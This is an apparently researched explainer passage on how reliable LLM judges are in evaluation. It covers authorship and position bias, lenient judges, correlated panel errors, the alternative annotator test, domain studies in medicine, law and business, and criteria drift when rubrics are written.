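Authorship labels can bias a judge separately from writing style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written text, which removed differences in style. Without authorship labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A team should therefore remove authors' names from the prompt, but it also needs a judge from another model family to avoid the effect of familiar writing.

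Judges are also susceptible to inputs that someone has crafted to mislead them, as *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) notes.

### Judges that approve almost everything

The biases described so far affect which of two answers a judge prefers. A judge that checks one output at a time can make a more serious mistake by approving nearly every output.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, tested how reliably LLMs judge feedback on code. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs, and the same 14 models then judged that feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it wrong, for example because it described code that the student hadn't written.

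Most judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would process 1,000 comments like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 925 correct comments | 888 | 37 |
| 75 incorrect comments | 56 | 19 |

The judge would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything, and two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary, describes this as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

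Leniency also makes differences between systems look smaller. If one model gives correct feedback 85% of the time and another does so 95% of the time, this judge would approve about 93% and 95% of their comments. The ten-point difference would shrink to about two points, which the team could easily miss in a small test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the mistakes, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the correct feedback. Because the data contains so few mistakes, its overall accuracy would be about 82%, and a team that ranked judges by accuracy would discard it.

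The study covers a single task, and its newest judges date from 2025. Newer judges may well be stricter, but high scores on JudgeBench don't prove it. Every JudgeBench pair contains a wrong answer, so the judge only has to find it, whereas a judge reading one comment has to decide whether anything is wrong.

### Swapping the order

To remove position bias, a team can run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. It can also run each comparison once in a random order. Over many comparisons, random ordering cancels any advantage for one position, but each verdict may still depend on the order.

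Judging each pair in both orders requires a second call and can also produce many ties. With Awuni and colleagues' judges, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the researchers counted all of those as ties. Random errors alone shouldn't reverse more than half the verdicts, so the order must have decided many of them. Counting these pairs as ties removes the influence of order, but it also discards anything the judge had correctly noticed about the answers.

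Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct errors caused by the answers themselves. A judge that favors padded replies or fails to detect an invented refund clause will make the same mistake in either position.

### Supplying a reference answer

A reference answer helps when a judge doesn't know the right answer and would otherwise accept a wrong one. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6. When it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given its own solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

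GPT-4 could often solve these problems on its own, but seeing a wrong answer led it to repeat the mistake. Having the judge first solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answer, prevents this as long as the judge can solve it correctly.

Giving judges correct reference answers from people doesn't remove every error either. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 judges on marking answers to trivia questions, with the accepted answers provided. The task was clear enough that individual people agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time. Only three judges came close to that level of agreement, and even their scores for a model could differ from the human score by up to five points. The better judges tended to be lenient, wrongly accepting more answers than they wrongly rejected. Judges sometimes failed to accept an answer that matched the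 reference word for word. Simply checking whether an answer contained the reference ranked the models being tested about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did.

### Panels and shared errors

If one judge is unreliable, a team can ask several and take a majority vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed panels of smaller models from different families, and these outperformed a single large judge across six datasets.

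Voting works by cancelling errors that the judges make separately. Suppose k judges make errors of similar size and the average correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. Their combined verdict is then about as informative as this many independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges is ρ = 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

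*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The judges' answers on some of those 51 may be reasonable minority readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed.

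Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 preference pairs:

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes | Average judge's accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open models | 0.18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
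| Six frontier judges and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from three different companies, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their panel was still the most accurate of the three panels, because a few strong judges can be more accurate together than many weak ones. Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence can also make a result look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, this produced a statistically significant winner, but the result was no longer significant when they counted each pair once.

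Averaging several judges' verdicts does not remove errors they share. If the judges all assume the usual 30-day returns window, they may all approve a refund reply that cites it, even if the shop's policy is different. Judges can also agree because they rely on the same shortcuts. In Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, three frontier judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation on individual outputs was only 0.72. The researchers attribute part of the agreement to surface features that all three judges relied on.

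Panels can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that its 21 judge configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. It also found much more overlap within model families than between them, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% overall, so disagreement is a useful sign that a person should check the verdict. A team without human labels can't know which judge is best, but using a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

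A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. In the Singapore study, the majority of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the incorrect feedback. Jain and colleagues tried a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object. It rejected more of the incorrect feedback, though still only 30.9%, and accepted 95.5% of the correct feedback. On the same cleaned-up data, the largest error in a model's estimated accuracy was 2.8 points with the veto and 4.8 with a majority vote. But the researchers needed human labels to choose four as the threshold.

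## In which domains can an LLM judge stand in for a person?

LLM judges and human raters both make mistakes, so a fair test compares the judge with an individual human rater rather than with a perfect score. Researchers have run such tests on tasks ranging from restaurant reviews to law exams, and whether a judge passes depends mainly on the task.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test. It needs at least three people to label the same set of items, which usually numbers 50 to 100.

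Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla at the shop each mark 100 refund replies as clear or unclear, and an LLM judge does the same. The test then takes one person at a time:

1. Set Ana's labels aside and treat Ben's and Carla's as the standard.
2. For each reply, check whether the judge's label or Ana's matches more of the remaining labels. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Compare how often the judge did at least as well as Ana with how often Ana did at least as well as the judge.
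4. Repeat with Ben set aside, and then Carla.

Say the judge does better than Ana on 10 replies, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 78. The judge then did at least as well on 88% of replies and Ana on 90%. The judge is slightly behind, but it is also much cheaper, so the test gives it an allowance, written ε. The judge beats Ana if

judge's share > Ana's share − ε

by more than chance would explain. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts. With ε at 0.15, the judge's 88% is well above the 75% it needs, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003. That is low enough to count as a win even after the correction for testing against three people.

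The *winning rate* is the share of people the judge beats. If it beats Ana and Ben but not Carla, its winning rate is 0.67. A judge passes at 0.5 or above, though a team can set a higher threshold when mistakes are serious.

The allowance is a value judgement, and it can be generous. With ε at 0.2, a judge could do worse than an expert on 30 of every 100 items and better on 12, and still win if the sample were large enough. But in a small sample, a good judge can fail because the test can't rule out luck.

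Passing also means only that the judge is about as good as one more annotator. If the shop replaced the majority vote of Ana, Ben and Carla with one judge, it would no longer have three people correcting each other's mistakes.

### Ordinary labelling tasks

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are the five tasks on which people chose between fixed labels:

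| Task | Raw agreement between people | Judges that passed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 86% | 5 |
| Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 79% | 5 |
| Emotional support in chatbot replies to queer teenagers | 69% | 2 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 66% | 0 |
| Relationship between two words | 33% | 2 |

No LLM judge passed the test on MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the well-known claim of over 80% agreement between LLM judges and people. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because each MT-Bench item had only about two human labels, so setting one person aside left only about one other as the standard.

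Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on features of colour, such as the number of colours, but the models struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry. On support for queer teenagers, all six models passed on sensitivity but failed on the same four of the other nine qualities. They often failed on qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of the context. A team that tested only the overall score could easily miss a quality that its judge assesses badly.

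Those models are now old, and the test is hard to use with crowdworkers, because it requires the same people to label every item and crowdworkers often label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that needs only three human labels per item, whoever gave them. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much the agreement among the three labels changes. It measures agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for more than two raters.

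The judge passes if the panel's disagreement is unlikely to have risen by more than a tenth. For example, if three people have an agreement score of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. A rise of one tenth would bring it to 0.44, so the agreement score of the panel with the judge must stay above about 0.56.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%). The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods, but this figure is somewhat inflated because more attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 datasets with at least one method.

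One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check of the test itself, because its photographs have correct labels as well as human ones. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, who was right 94% of the time. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test therefore seems to identify accurate judges when there is a right answer, but most of the judgements that companies want to automate don't have one.

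### Medicine and mental health

Clinical work includes checking whether a summary matches a patient's record, which is fairly well defined, and deciding whether a counsellor's reply is empathetic, which is not. In their review of healthcare studies, Li and colleagues collected results from some of those that compared judges with human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
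| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The medians are respectable, but they come from a small part of the 134 studies in the review, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish. Few of these figures come with a measure of how well experts agree with each other, so a raw agreement of 0.83 might be as high as the agreement between two doctors or much lower.

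LLM judges tend to do well on narrow factual checks. In one study, a judge checked 13,290 statements from narratives of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them. The highest figure, 96%, came from a panel of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Figures for mental-health counselling are mostly lower. One judge reached 73% agreement, and in another study GPT-4o's scores for replies on five aspects of safety had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' scores.

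The subject alone doesn't determine whether an LLM judge can stand in for a person. The highest correlation in the review, 0.94, came from psychosocial safety, where DeepSeek-R1 scored one dimension of a five-part rubric. The lowest raw agreement came from a task that sounds purely technical. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a link between a biomedical term and a standard concept was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated, and it agreed with experts on 66% of cases. Choosing between these four labels takes specialist knowledge, even though they are easy to state.

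The choice of human standard can change the result as much as the choice of judge. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first figure is weak evidence that the judge could replace an expert, because the judge has to match only one of them, which gets easier with every expert added.

Li and colleagues also describe judges that handled medical language fluently but missed its meaning. Judges checking predicted diagnosis codes confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled patients' past conditions, which made the system under test look better than it was. In a study of clinical summaries, judges were poor at spotting made-up facts and redundancy. For some qualities, their scores matched experts' ratings less closely than did those from BERTScore, an older metric that compares a text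 with a reference using embeddings.

### German law exams

Law has explicit standards and trained graders, and the graders still disagree a lot. *BenGER* cites a study in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for each answer were an average of 6.5 points apart.

To test whether LLM judges could work as graders, *BenGER* used 45 solutions to 15 exam-style cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working alone, one from a person working with AI and one from an LLM. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution blind, and the author of the case, who was not blind, added a fourth grade.

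The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did well on the usual measures. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60. Across all 45 solutions, its average score was only 0.01 points out of 100 below the reviewers', but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On a typical solution, the judge's score was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average. An error that large could change whether a student near the pass mark of 50 passes, though human graders are no more reliable. The three reviewers' scores for the same solution spanned 23.9 points on average.

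The researchers then ran the alternative annotator test with six judges. On the solutions that people had written, alone or with AI, two judges passed:

| Judge | Winning rate against five blind reviewers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B | 0.20 or less |

With only five reviewers, one reviewer's result can decide whether the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, but no reviewer here graded more than 21. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95, which is too wide to distinguish a judge that nearly always fails from one that nearly always passes.

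A second version of the test used the case author's grade as the only standard and checked whether the judge or each blind reviewer came closer to it. GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on human-written solutions. On LLM-written ones it scored 0.00, so it didn't beat a single reviewer. The paper calls the allowance of 0.2 in this version "stricter", but a larger allowance makes the test easier, so the judge failed on LLM-written solutions even with an easier test.

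Part of that collapse may come from the small sample. The LLMs wrote only 15 of the 45 solutions, so each reviewer graded about nine of them, which may be too few to show that even a good judge beat any reviewer. But other results also suggest that the judges did worse on LLM-written solutions. The winning rate fell for all six judges, and GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the blind reviewers dropped from 0.76 to 0.64, and from 0.76 to 0.62 on whether the legal result was correct. LLM-written solutions may be harder to grade because an LLM can produce the expected structure of a legal opinion even when it gets the law wrong.

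This is awkward for benchmark builders, who need the judge to score LLM-written solutions. The judge looks safer for ranking systems, which is *BenGER*'s main purpose. The other five judges put the 12 systems in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.92 to 0.97). Working with AI also raised people's scores by similar amounts under both kinds of grading, 15.7 points with the main judge and about 14 with the blind reviewers.

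### Reasoning about human rights

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, studied a more contested kind of legal judgement. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it reason towards a decision. The Court follows four steps in such cases, considering whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, then whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society.

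Three senior law students rated 60 of the model's answers, with the Court's own reasoning beside them. They marked whether each step was present and scored its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. Three LLM judges followed the same protocol:

| Judge | Match on whether a step was present | Correlation with students on comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 0.24 |
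| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97% | 0.16 |

The match on presence is limited evidence for the judge, because the students found about 98% of the steps present and a judge that always answered yes would have done just as well.

The correlations look like a clear failure, and Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid. The judges agreed with one another (alpha 0.41) much more than the students did (0.09), which suggests that the judges shared a standard the students didn't.

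But an alpha of 0.09 also casts doubt on the human ratings. Omar and colleagues recommend against testing a replacement when agreement between people is below 0.2. Raina and colleagues point out that alpha is low partly because most ratings were 4 or 5, and that the students were within a point of each other 87% of the time. Even so, when scores vary this little, there are few differences for a judge to predict.

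A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 9% of the variation in one student's scores reflects something that all three would recognise. Averaging three students raises that share to

3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

A judge that detected the shared part perfectly would then correlate with the average at √0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is mediocre compared with that ceiling, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is poor. The study doesn't show that a fourth law student would have done better than GPT-5.5.

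Students and LLM judges ranked three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order, so developers could have used any of the judges to choose the best prompt. But the judges would have misled them about what to fix. With two of the three prompts, the judges scored the reasoning about legitimate aims lowest, while the students found the most serious weaknesses in the reasoning about necessity.

In that last step, the Court weighs practical matters. In a case about printouts sent to a prisoner in Türkiye, it accepted that staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of photocopied pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's answers missed this point. A judge of these answers has to recognise that this omission is serious even when the rest of the paragraph reads like competent legal analysis.

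### Business decisions

Professional work often has no single correct answer, though people in the field can recognise a good one. OpenAI's *GDPval* grader agreed with experts slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other. A newer study found that one judge agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other, but was still misleading.

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about decisions in European companies, drawing on cases they had worked on. Six models answered every question. Two experts graded each answer with a five-part rubric and a checklist written for that question, and also ranked the six answers. The study took more than 4,000 hours of expert time.

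The researchers gave the same work to one LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On these figures, the judge is a better guide to an expert's view than another expert would be. It also put the six models in the same overall order as the experts did. It exaggerated the differences between them, however:

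| Model | Rubric, experts | Rubric, judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

On the rubric, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.10 points for the experts and 1.82 for the judge. On the checklist, the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 was 3.5 points for the experts and 9.9 for the judge. A company deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price could easily choose differently depending on whose scores it saw. The experts scored Mistral Large just above the study's rubric pass mark of 3, while the judge scored it clearly below.

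A simple explanation for the judge's high correlation with experts is that individual experts are noisy. Two experts' rubric scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, so a judge that applied one standard to all 413 questions could match each expert better than a second expert with different habits would. Arnal and colleagues argue instead that the high correlation is an artefact of the judge's more variable scores. That can't be the full explanation, because Kendall's tau uses only the order of the answers, which doesn't change when the scores are stretched.

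If so, the judge can rank the models well even though it measures the gaps between them poorly. The study tested only one judge, so another might have produced gaps closer to the experts'.

### Which features predict success?

A reference answer helps most when only one answer is right, as with Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions. In the human-rights study, the judges had the Court's own reasoning as a reference and still agreed only weakly with the students. A judgment shows one good way to reason through a case, but not how far another argument can depart from it before becoming worse. The *BenGER* judge also tended to disagree with its reviewers when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference. A reference isn't always necessary. All 11 judges that Omar and colleagues tried on restaurant reviews passed, presumably because sentiment in a review is easy for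 anyone to recognise.

Explicit standards also help, but less than one might hope. The *BenGER* judge agreed with reviewers more on the legal result and on spotting the issues than on terminology and form. In *EuroExec*, agreement was higher on the checklist than on the rubric, both among the experts and between the judge and the experts. But agreement on linking biomedical terms was the lowest in its group, even though the labels were fully explicit. Writing down a standard doesn't give the judge the knowledge to apply it. A written standard can also leave out things experts care about, so code can pass every test and still fail a maintainer's review.

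Agreement among people is the most tempting predictor, and the table of ordinary labelling tasks seems to support it, since the two tasks with the highest agreement had the most passes. The larger set of datasets breaks the pattern:

| Dataset | Agreement among people | Best agreement with a judge on the panel | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.61 | None |
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 0.88 | 0.90 | Some |
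| Flickr8k-Expert (image captions) | 0.87 | 0.85 | None |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | All |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.18 | None |

The best judge narrowly failed the test on captions. The test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. People agreed at 0.87 on this task, so agreement could fall by only about 0.013, and the judge lowered it by 0.02. This test is harder to pass when people agree closely, and the same drop would have been well within the limit on a task where they disagreed more.

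Disagreement among people can't explain the result for loneliness. They agreed almost perfectly, and adding the best judge cut agreement by about a third, so the judges were missing what the annotators recognised. A judge can also succeed where people often disagree. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgements, agreement among people was only 0.38, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel raised it to 0.45.

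Agreement among people also determines whether a judge's passing means anything. On several datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or voices, agreement among people was 0.12 or less. A judge can pass there because replacing one nearly random vote with another changes nothing. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

None of these studies clearly contradicts the idea that a judge's test results are more likely to hold when the outputs it will score are similar to those it was tested on. GPT-5.4-mini passed when it judged solutions written by people but failed when it judged solutions written by LLMs. In one study in the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. These are only two cases, and the first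 rests on 15 solutions. But trained evaluators run the same risk, so a shop that has tested its judge on staff replies should also have people label some of the LLM's replies.

Whether an LLM judge can stand in for a person also depends on the decision the team has to make. In all three 2026 studies on law and business, the judges were better at ranking systems than at making finer judgments. They ranked the three prompts in the same order as the law students did, and the six models tested on business tasks in the same order as the experts did. They were much less reliable at grading a single solution, finding the weakest step in an argument, or estimating how far one system led another.

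## Can the criteria be written before the outputs are seen?

A judge can apply only the criteria it is given, and teams usually want to write those criteria before the system has produced many outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine developers try to turn their criteria into automatic checks. The developers kept changing their criteria as they graded outputs. The researchers called this *criteria drift* and concluded that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging some outputs.

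### How EvalGen builds its checks

The developers used EvalGen, a tool that turns the prompt of an LLM system into a set of pass-or-fail checks on its outputs:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in ordinary language, such as a word limit or a tone. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria, and decides whether code or an LLM judge should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the system's outputs.
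3. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that the candidate checks suggest are bad and outputs that look fine.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the user's grades.

EvalGen measures the match with two rates. An output fails if at least one check rejects it. *Coverage* is then the reject rate on bad outputs, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that fail. A single figure combines them:

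alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Suppose the shop's manager grades 20 refund replies and finds 8 of them bad. The checks reject 6 of the bad replies and 3 of the 12 good ones, so coverage is 75%, the false failure rate is 25% and alignment is 75%. Adding another check might catch the last two bad replies, but it can't lower the false failure rate, because a reply fails if any check rejects it.

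Before the study, Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also rejected 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of medical consultations, each tool caught only a third of the bad outputs. Human input on the criteria helped on one of the two tasks, and neither tool produced checks that a team could safely run unsupervised.

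### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

In the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. The nine developers had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for its outputs. They could easily get a decent first draft of the criteria from GPT-4, and eight of them were pleasantly surprised by how well its suggestions matched what they wanted.

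Once they started grading, five of the developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had a rule that everything extracted should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke it even once, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several realised they needed to change earlier grades. One developer twice failed an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with previous grades.

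Developers could agree on a rule but interpret it differently. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the system shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, a search for the # character, which suited only the second. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the developers gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

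### Three reasons for changing a criterion

Shankar and colleagues use one name for all these revisions, but the revisions seem to have different causes, and a team should respond to each kind differently.

Sometimes people discover a standard they already held. The developer who didn't want Nike extracted from "#Nike" might have said so at once if anyone had asked. If all drift were like this, reading a few dozen outputs before writing the criteria would prevent most of it.

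Sometimes people change their standard rather than clarify it. The developers who went from "all" proper nouns to "most" lowered their standard after seeing what the model could manage. Their early and late grades then measure different things, and someone has to decide which standard is right.

New outputs can also raise questions that nobody had considered. One developer noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag while others gave only the brand name, and had to decide whether the brand name alone was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said. Such questions can keep arising as long as the system produces new kinds of output, for example after a model upgrade.

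Some revisions to criteria correct the judge and don't reflect a change in what people want. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of a criteria-writing tool called EvalAssist, describes a user who added an instruction to review each summary independently of the others. The user presumably had the same idea of a good summary as before. But people often have trouble both instructing the judge and deciding what they want. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners who were writing criteria for news headlines. One found it hard both to express the criteria in a way the model would understand and to work out what makes a headline good. Another struggled because the tool had them write criteria before they saw any outputs.

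Separate evidence suggests that raters' standards change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with one idea appearing in both. The idea hadn't changed, so any change in its rating had to come from the rater, through either a new standard or inconsistency.

Reading outputs can also narrow what people look for. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts, lay users and five LLMs for criteria on nutrition and maths teaching, first from the prompt alone and again after seeing outputs. The criteria drifted, as in the EvalGen study, and converged, because all three groups now wrote criteria about features present in the outputs. The outputs may have shown them what mattered, but a quality that every output lacks is easy to overlook, and criteria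 fitted to flawed outputs may accept the flaws.

### What nine people on one task can show

The EvalGen study has several clear cases showing that competent developers can't always write complete criteria in advance, but it can't show how common or how serious drift is. The participants had answered a call for people interested in this problem, nearly all of them worked on the same task, and the tool encouraged them to edit the criteria. GPT-4 had drafted most of the criteria, so some revisions may only have corrected its wording. Participants also never regraded the same outputs under unchanged criteria, so some of the changed grades could be ordinary inconsistency.

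Forty-minute sessions also cannot show that criteria never settle. Shankar and colleagues consider this objection and doubt that more time would have helped, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. They compare this to courts, which keep revisiting old definitions as new cases arrive. The comparison is reasonable but only an analogy, and there is at least one counterexample. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts developed criteria for a chatbot over several sessions and made no major structural changes to them after using it.

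People can also write useful criteria before seeing any answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction without seeing the answers. LLM judges that used these rubrics were much better at picking the answer people preferred. However, reviewers later spot-checked some of the rubrics against model answers, and a rubric can miss a good deal and still identify the better of two answers. The EvalGen study's conclusion would therefore be too strong without the word "completely". Writing useful criteria in advance looks quite feasible, but they are likely to have gaps.

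### A rubric that leaves out the main thing

One gap can be enough to reverse a result. Suppose a customer writes that her new coat arrived torn and that she needs one for a trip on Saturday. Both of the replies below promise a refund. Reply C also says when the money will arrive. Reply D forgets to, but tells her that a nearby branch has the same coat and will hold it for her. Nearly every customer would prefer D. The shop scores both with its usual weighted rubric:

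| Criterion | Weight | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct refund amount | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the decision | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when the money will arrive | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the customer's frustration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Every mark in the table is correct, so a better judge would only make the wrong result more certain. Suppose a judge marks the first, second and fourth criteria perfectly but is right about the arrival date only 80% of the time, with independent errors on the two replies. C then wins 64% of the time, D wins 4%, and the rest are ties. At 95% accuracy on the arrival date, C wins 90% of the time and D almost never, and with a perfect judge C always wins.

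The usual test of a judge wouldn't reveal the problem either, because people marking the same four criteria would agree with the judge on all of them. The team would have to ask people which reply they prefer overall, then examine the cases where the rubric scores don't match those preferences.

Adding "helps with the problem the customer wrote about" to the rubric fixes this case only if the new criterion has enough weight. With a weight of 5, D wins by 0.87 to 0.67. With a weight of 1, C still wins, because D loses two points for the missing date.

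### Rubrics written by models

Experts are expensive, so developers increasingly have LLMs write the rubrics, often a separate one for every request. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers, changing only the judge's rubric. With model-written rubrics, the best methods picked the preferred answer about 58% of the time. With human-written rubrics, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher.

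The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but often missed unstated requirements. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, adds that generated rubrics lean towards surface features such as format and length, and that extra computation doesn't solve the problem. It also cites evidence that rubrics differ greatly from one model to another, so what counts as a good output depends partly on which model writes the rubric.

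The gap would probably be smaller than 27 points on everyday requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in only 40% of these pairs, when guessing would get 50%.

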